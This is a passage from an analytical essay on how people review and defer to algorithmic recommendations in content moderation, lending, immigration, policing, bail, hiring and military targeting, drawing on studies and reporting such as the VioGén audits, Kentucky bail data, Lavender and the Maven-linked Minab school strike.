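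But checking only automated removals would take fewer people. Facebook made about 19.3 million of them in the EU in six months. At one minute each, checking them all would take about 340 people working full time, or about 150 if they skipped spam. The real number would be higher, since moderators need breaks and the right languages, and difficult posts take longer. Even so, volume alone does not explain why nobody reviews most of these removals. It is a better explanation for fake accounts, since Facebook automatically closed more than 105 million accounts in the EU in the same period.

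A better objection to that proposal is that it would harm moderators. Removed posts include some of the most disturbing material on the platform, and checking all of them would expose people to content that automation can spare them. Meta wants AI to take over tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and Aswad and colleagues list relief for reviewers as a potential benefit. People do not need to reassess a known image of child abuse each time someone uploads it. Automation can also find more violations. In Meta's early tests, AI caught over twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

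To address both concerns, a platform could leave exact matches of the worst images to software and have moderators review random samples of everything else, including posts that would otherwise rank too low for review. Moderators would still see only a small fraction of posts, but the company would learn what the ranking missed and could correct a faulty threshold or restore a wrongly banned cartoon for everyone at once.

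## Default recommendations and human deference

A default recommendation is a suggested outcome that takes effect unless a person changes it, or that is easier to accept than to reject. The "decline" on the loan officer's screen at the second bank is an example. Filters and rankings can keep a case from reaching anyone, but a default recommendation goes to someone who is free to reject it. How much control that person loses depends on why they accept the recommendation.

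### Four reasons to accept

An officer may accept "decline" because the tool has usually been right on similar loans. But the officer may also accept it because checking takes effort, and reading a year of bank statements would hold up the rest of the queue. Accepting also avoids paperwork, since the bank asks for a justification only when the officer rejects the proposal. The officer may also fear blame, because the file shows who overrode the tool if the plumber gets the loan and stops paying, while nobody finds out if a declined plumber would have repaid.

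An officer's deference gives the applicant assurance only if it comes from the tool's accuracy, because an overworked officer who dreads paperwork and blame would accept a bad tool's proposals too. The right remedy also depends on why officers defer. A bank can give them more time, ask for a reason whether they accept or override a proposal, or share responsibility for overrides, but none of this will improve decisions if officers follow the tool because it judges borrowers better than they do.

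### What a check is worth, and to whom

Suppose the tool proposes the wrong outcome in 5% of cases, and each error costs the applicant 1,000 euros. A check catches 80% of errors and takes ten minutes, which the officer values at 5 euros. Errors rarely come to light, so the blame and embarrassment from accepting one are equivalent to an average loss of 20 euros for the officer. Correcting an error takes another 5 euros' worth of paperwork.

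A check finds an error in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of cases, so it gains the officer an average of 0.04 × (20 − 5) = 0.60 euros but costs 5 euros. The officer therefore does better by never checking, even though each check would save applicants an average of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 euros, eight times its cost.

Abolishing the paperwork would raise the officer's gain to only 0.80 euros. To make checking worthwhile for the officer, the bank would have to make an accepted error cost them more than 130 euros, or set aside paid time for checks so that checking no longer takes time from other work.

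With a better tool that makes errors in only 0.5% of cases, a check saves applicants 4 euros and costs 5, so accepting without checking makes sense for everyone if the errors are spread evenly. If they all fall on the self-employed, who make up a tenth of applicants, 5% of self-employed applicants get a wrong proposal. The officer should check the proposals for those applicants and accept the rest without checking.

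Blame can also keep an officer who has checked and has doubts from overriding the tool. Suppose a mistaken override costs the officer 200 euros in blame, compared with 20 for a mistaken acceptance, and the paperwork still costs 5. If *r* is the probability that the tool is wrong, overriding is better for the officer only when 20*r* > 200(1 − *r*) + 5, which requires *r* to be above 93%. An officer who is 80% sure that the tool is wrong will therefore accept its proposal. If both mistakes did equal harm and drew equal blame, and there was no paperwork, the officer would override whenever *r* was above 50%.

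### The Home Office's case tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to propose what immigration staff should do next about a migrant's case. In a notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC "provides recommendations only". A member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it, and there are no targets for either. IPIC also ranks cases by priority.

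Staff who reject a recommendation have to tick boxes and write an explanation, but for those who accept one "no explanation is required". These rules appear in training documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests, according to EIN, a British immigration law website. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, arguing in a 94-page submission that they break privacy law, according to Computer Weekly.

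Explanations of rejections help managers find out where a tool's rules go wrong. The Home Office could keep that benefit and reduce the pressure to accept by also asking staff for a short explanation of a random sample of acceptances. The difference in paperwork does not show how many recommendations staff would have rejected if both responses had taken equal effort. To find out, the Home Office could equalise the paperwork in some offices and compare their rejection rates with those of other offices.

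### VioGén and the 95% figure

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. An officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software calculates a risk level. The level affects how much protection the woman receives, from an occasional discreet check to regular patrols and a place in a shelter. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low.

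*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that, according to officials, police accept Viogén's risk score about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the 95% to a 2014 study. The later reports may be repeating that measurement, so they are weak evidence about what officers do now.

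Even a current figure of 95% would not prove much, for the reasons given earlier about override rates. A more informative finding from the Eticas audit, reposted by the AI Incident Database, is that officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked. A heavy workload does not make the software more accurate, so this suggests some officers accept scores to save effort. The evidence is limited because the audit's sample did not represent victims and lawyers in general.

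The most serious criticism of VioGén is that women it rated as low risk were later killed. The Times investigation found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk in a judicial review of 98 killings of women it had assessed. However, most women get low ratings. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were in the groups facing little risk. If that share was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were killed at roughly four times the rate of the others, even though the police gave them more protection. The scores therefore seem to help distinguish women at higher risk from those at lower risk. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, calls VioGén "among the best things available" in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts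 to forecast gender violence*.

Following a good score can still be a mistake when the officer has seen something the score leaves out. Researchers cannot tell from acceptance rates and death counts what officers would have decided without the score, but they can find out through experiments in which they withhold or change the advice.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

In the University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people in the United States completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, they had a job description, five résumés and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, to test whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

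The six advice conditions were no advice, neutral advice, and four kinds of biased advice. Neutral advice recommended a candidate from each group. Biased advice was moderate or severe, and either followed stereotypes about race and job status or went against them. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then used those rates or reversed them. Participants saw no advice in their first scenario, then neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order.

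The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates instead of one, arranged by the group the advice favoured.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
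| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI advice, people chose fairly evenly between the groups, and neutral advice made no statistically significant difference. When the advice was severely biased and the job was high-status, they favoured the AI's preferred group about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. When the advice was moderately biased, they chose each group at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's, so human review removed almost none of the bias.

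The researchers had asked other people to rate the work histories and used the four rated most alike for each job, so the qualified candidates were equally good by design. Following the advice therefore didn't lower the quality of these participants' choices, and someone with four minutes and four similar résumés may reasonably use a hint to break the tie. The harm comes when one tool breaks thousands of ties in favour of the same group, a pattern no single participant could see.

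The researchers also simulated the advice and set its bias directly. It never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the analysis excluded scenarios in which participants chose that person. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would follow advice to interview someone clearly worse.

Some participants seem to have resisted a bias they could recognise. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe advice moved choices by only about 4 percentage points on average when it matched stereotypes, compared with 49 points when it contradicted them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand appeared to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

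### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published its full report in 2025, found much weaker deference. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of effort, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how well each applicant had done. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one left them out.

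Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's grades, with a warning that relying on that model could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the models were trained on the same applicants they graded, so a real employer's tool might deserve less trust.

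Weak deference still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared under the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Their own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices equally strongly with and without AI, so human oversight added their biases to the model's.

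The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why deference was strong in one and weak in the other. One plausible reason is that people may rely on a recommendation most when they have no opinion of their own. The Washington participants had little besides the advice to distinguish the candidates, while the European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income, education and interview score.

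People may also follow advice when it agrees with an opinion they already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, call this "selective adherence". In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they followed it more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of its source. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them more alert to it.

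### Judges and the fear of blame

A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Court officers calculated a score from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the default recommendation for defendants at low or moderate risk, but officers calculated risk the same way as before.

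Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation made release without money bail 30–40% more common (for example, a rise from 30% to about 40% of cases). This estimate accounts for judges having considered the risk level in only about 80% of cases before the law required it.

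Albright attributes the change to blame, since a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it if a defendant commits a crime after release. Better prediction does not explain the change, because the recommendation gave judges almost no new information about risk. Paperwork does not explain it either, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

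That fits the evidence, but judges may also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what lawmakers wanted. The law's threshold was a policy choice. It led to a recommendation of leniency in 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32%. A threshold of about 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched the judges' existing practice. A judge who became more lenient because elected lawmakers asked for it was following a policy rather than deferring to a calculation.

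Elections provide clearer evidence that fear of blame makes judges defer to software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or were rearrested. The software is no more accurate before an election, but a judge has more to lose then from releasing someone it has labelled high-risk.

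### When overrides make decisions worse

Judges who override an algorithm's recommendations do not necessarily make better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain, which amounted to 18% of all recommendations.

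A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if the judge is good at telling who is dangerous. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

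The judges could override the algorithm, but on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have alone, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

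The result depends on judging bail decisions by missed court dates and new arrests, which the law intends those decisions to prevent. Angelova and colleagues found similar results with several other definitions of misconduct. But judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The study is a fair test of the overrides those judges made, but it doesn't test what a person can learn by asking questions, as the clerk at the first bank did.

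Other studies that Angelova and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether people have good reason to depart from recommendations. Hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and most departures from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

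Mistakes are harder to define at sentencing, because the law allows judges to consider more than the risk of reoffending. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. This counts against the tool's promised benefits, but it is also what we would expect if judges kept control and pursued those other aims.

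The broadest evidence is Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Working together tended to improve the result where people were better than the AI and to worsen it where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so human review may now worsen more decisions.

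### When deference is good judgement

Accepting a recommendation without checking it is good judgement when the reviewer has evidence that the tool does well on this kind of case, the likely harm from an error is small compared with the time and effort of checking, and the reviewer would stop accepting recommendations if either condition changed. On the evidence from the bail study, most of the judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm more often. A judge who did so after seeing their own results would still be using their judgement. A court could also require its weaker judges to follow the algorithm, which would openly delegate their decisions to it.

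Deference is a loss of control when people accept a tool's recommendation whether or not it is right. A loan officer may know that the scoring program ignores cash deposits and still accept "decline" for a self-employed plumber, because an override requires a long form and the supervisor dislikes overrides. The officer has the information and authority to approve the loan, but the bank has made them too hard to use.

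An organisation can test which kind of deference it has by changing one condition at a time. It could give some randomly chosen reviewers more time, ask others to explain acceptances as well as rejections, and promise a third group that nobody will penalise a reasonable override. It would then check a sample of each group's decisions against the full files. If a group corrects more of the tool's errors without overturning many correct proposals, the old conditions were suppressing good judgement. If it mainly overturns correct proposals, the obstacles to overriding were preventing some mistakes.

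Reviewers cannot detect every problem this way, because a bias may be visible only across many cases. In the Washington experiment, a participant could defend each choice between equally good candidates, and more time with the résumés would not have revealed which group the tool favoured overall. An employer has to check its combined results for bias, and someone there needs the authority to change the tool.

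## Rapid approval in military targeting

Armed forces use software to find, rank and propose targets, and they usually keep a person to approve each strike. That person is much like the loan officer who can accept "decline" with one click, except that nobody can reverse a strike on appeal. The evidence is weaker than for bail or hiring because armed forces publish little about how they choose targets, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials.

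### From surveillance data to a strike

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". The table gives a simplified version, with examples from two systems: Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers say they used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, an American platform built by the software company Palantir.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
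| Collection | Stores drone video, radar, satellite images and text reports | Choose where to point the sensors |
| Fusion | Combines the feeds on one map | Read the map |
| Selection | Detects vehicles in video, or scores people and buildings | Choose the training examples and the cut-off |
| Ranking | Puts possible targets in order of priority | Set the priorities |
| Proposal | Suggests a target and a weapon | Check as much as time allows |
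| Approval | Nothing | Accept or reject |
| Strike and assessment | Helps estimate the damage | Fire, and look at the results |

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, says that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Smart System, aimed to combine data from drones, radar, satellites and text so that the military could track targets faster. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Defense One (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI tools also helped to assess the damage afterwards. Approval is the one step in the table that people still do alone, using information that software has gathered, combined and ranked.

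Early steps in hiring and lending take away control mainly by removing cases, but in targeting the more dangerous error is to add one. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi takes this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander decided to attack, but would not have faced that decision if the software had not detected the vehicle.

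Mistakes can also enter before anyone has proposed a target. In September 2026, CNN reported on a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which AI had helped produce. An officer who reads only the conclusion of such a report, and not the data behind it, cannot easily tell that it is wrong.

### Twenty seconds or an hour

Maven helped with attacks on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis by O'Connor (2026). In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers admitted spending about 20 seconds on each strike they approved, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. Together, the two figures illustrate how speed affects review, but the combination does not describe either war. The figures come from different systems and different armies, and nobody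 has reported how long American officers spent on each Iranian target.

| Review time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in 24 hours without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |

At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve a list of 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. If each target received an hour of review, finishing the list in a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

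That is not many people for the US military, so volume alone doesn't force anyone into 20-second checks, although reviewers with the right training and languages may be scarce. A better reason for haste is that some targets move. A missile launcher crew may fire and drive off within minutes, in which case an hour of review would mean not striking. A naval base doesn't move, and analysts can check it in the months or years before a war. Time pressure on the day of a strike explains a cursory check of a fixed building only if nobody checked it properly beforehand.

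Faster software also tends to make the shortage worse. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's systems generated more targets in a day than human personnel could produce in a year. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that it is becoming harder to ensure meaningful human control over what they strike.

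### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, gives the fullest account of very short reviews. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many features they shared with known militants. Fortune (2024) notes in its summary that the data behind the system also included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them so that the army could bomb them at home, often with their families and neighbours.

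The officers knew that Lavender misidentified people about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, even by the system's own loose criteria. Officers mostly used the 20 seconds they spent on each target to confirm that the target was a man.

Checking only whether a target is male can correct very few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who never makes a mistake about a target's sex will correct 10 errors and approve the other 90. The officer would approve a man whom the system had marked because he bought a militant's old phone. To catch that error, the officer would have to look at why the system had marked him, and the officers said nobody required them to do this.

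Early in the war, the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking its reasons or examining the raw intelligence, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes. Abraham's sources said that this followed a manual check of several hundred names, which found the system right in about 90% of cases. If the sources are right, this was an open delegation in which people with the authority to do so measured the error rate and decided to stop reviewing most individuals.

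Sampling is a reasonable way to learn an error rate, but someone still had to judge whether one wrong name in ten was acceptable when the consequence was a bomb on a family home. The sample's error rate might also no longer apply after the army lowered the cut-off score to get more names, because people with lower scores resemble known militants less.

Several experts interviewed by +972 Magazine objected to headlines about machines that choose whom to kill, because they can obscure who is responsible. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the problem also lay in how the army used the systems, and "those are human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant argued that an army can use AI to justify what it already wanted to do. The officers' accounts support this. They said commanders, not Lavender, had loosened the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilian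 deaths they would accept in a strike, in some cases to hundreds for one senior militant.

The objection is convincing about the commanders, but it doesn't show that a person controlled each death. Like the second bank's risk manager, the commanders set the rule without looking at individual cases, and the officers looked too briefly for a different view of the evidence to change the outcome. This doesn't reduce the commanders' responsibility.

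The Israeli military disputes the account, saying the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. All six sources for the account are anonymous, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims.

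The accounts of six officers with direct experience are still substantial evidence, and the officers had obvious reasons to stay anonymous. The word "advisory" describes only the officers' formal authority, so it doesn't settle the dispute either. The army could resolve much of it by publishing how long officers spent on each name, what they opened on their screens, and how many of Lavender's errors they caught.

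### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven started with algorithms that searched drone footage for objects. Google was its first big technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role in targeting, and Palantir took over. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command used the Maven Smart System by March 2026 and that the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, planned to give it permanent funding.

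On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts go as high as 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times, which reports this, adds that the school had a website and was active on social media.

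The US government had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike when The Yeshiva World published *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) in September, but several news organisations have quoted American officials confirming that the United States carried it out. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

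How the school became a target is less certain. The main source is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the Bloomberg investigation at length. The officials described failures at three points.

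American databases still listed the compound as a military site, although a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team went from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

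Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but in this case it did not. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, people stopped checking the age of the data, and some of them believed Maven was doing it, though Palantir says this was never the software's function. This would be closer to drift than the reported use of Lavender was, because nobody seems to have decided that the software should do the check.

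Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes further than the evidence. The officials named several causes, and the error in the database was years older than the war. Analysts with hours for each target might have made the same mistake by relying on the same entry. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former officers and people familiar with the campaign held humans responsible. GZERO Media also warned that people blame AI for failures even without evidence that anyone used it.

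But a slower process would have given reviewers more chances to catch the mistake. A reviewer who searched for the site online might have found the school's web page in a few minutes. Outsiders cannot know whether anyone would have searched, and the inquiry should answer that question.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He is probably right, and that helps establish who is accountable, but it doesn't show what the person saw, how long they had to decide, or whether anything on the screen suggested that the entry was old.

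The Pentagon passed its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report carried by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had released no findings as of 26 November.

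Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human review missed. Some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with anything odd sent to a person, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times.

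A comparison of that kind could well have flagged the school in Minab, and software can run it on every target without slowing anyone down. But reviewers may start to treat the absence of a warning as clearance, an expectation that reportedly failed in February. Central Command could measure this by planting out-of-date entries in a practice target list and switching off some of the warnings.

### The military case for speed and accuracy

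Commanders want speed because the enemy is also making decisions. Destroying a launcher an hour sooner can prevent an attack on a city or a ship, and striking many sites at once gives the enemy no time to disperse. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Researchers who are wary of Maven agree that it changed the pace. According to Vision of Humanity, the United States rapidly and simultaneously carried out operations that would have taken weeks in earlier conflicts, such as attacks on leaders combined with large missile barrages.

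Careful review can also lead to deaths. If it gives a crew an extra ten minutes to launch a missile at a barracks, the delay may kill people whom nobody counts as victims of slow targeting. Central Command also needs a way to handle far more drone video than its analysts could watch, and software that searches all of it may find an ambulance as well as a launcher.

Advocates also argue, with some reason, that AI makes strikes more accurate. Tired and frightened people make terrible mistakes even without software to mislead them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A system that had reliably shown the crew that the aircraft was a scheduled flight would have prevented those deaths. Palantir calls Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case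 of war".

Speed is easiest to justify against moving targets and in the first hours of a war. It is harder to justify against fixed buildings, and harder still as a way to win a war. After a month, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace of strikes with military success. That is a criticism of strategy, and fast targeting may still have protected soldiers and sailors.

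Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, doubts that AI improves accuracy by itself. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies the existing process can repeat that error faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis also says militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

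### Civilian deaths in Somalia

An army that kept such records could compare its strikes before and after it adopted AI. Shabibi attempted this comparison from outside the military, using Airwars's counts of civilian harm from alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from which the deaths per strike in the table are calculated.

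| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from more frequent strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 before Maven to a little over 30 of 153 afterwards, but samples that small often differ by as much, so the rise could be chance.

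The strikes may have increased because of Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, but they may also have increased without it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the new rules allowed strikes on anyone deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabaab, even if that person posed no threat to the United States, and required less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

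The timing favours the change of rules as an explanation. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that the annual rate of American attacks had tripled since April 2017, which was before Maven arrived. The earlier rule change also blurs the comparison, because the "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would be a fairer test of Maven's effect, but it would leave few strikes to work with.

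Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate AI's effect. The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm to civilians, so the burden of proof is on advocates who say it did.

The early technology was poor. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the risks of getting things wrong there were not as high, meaning the risks to the operation. All of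 this is weak evidence about the system's accuracy in 2026, after eight more years of development.

### Who trusts the software too much

If reviewers have little time, how readily they believe the software matters a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer and could then change it, in some conditions after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

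People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the AI was described also made a difference.

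The result suggests that a short introductory course could make sceptical officers credulous, and that armies should test their reviewers after training instead of assuming that it helped. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. A trained officer has more skill and more at stake, and may also be under pressure from a commander to approve many targets quickly. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did not include such pressure, and the Kentucky and election studies of judges suggest that it could matter as much as what officers know about AI.

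### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, while Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for it. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

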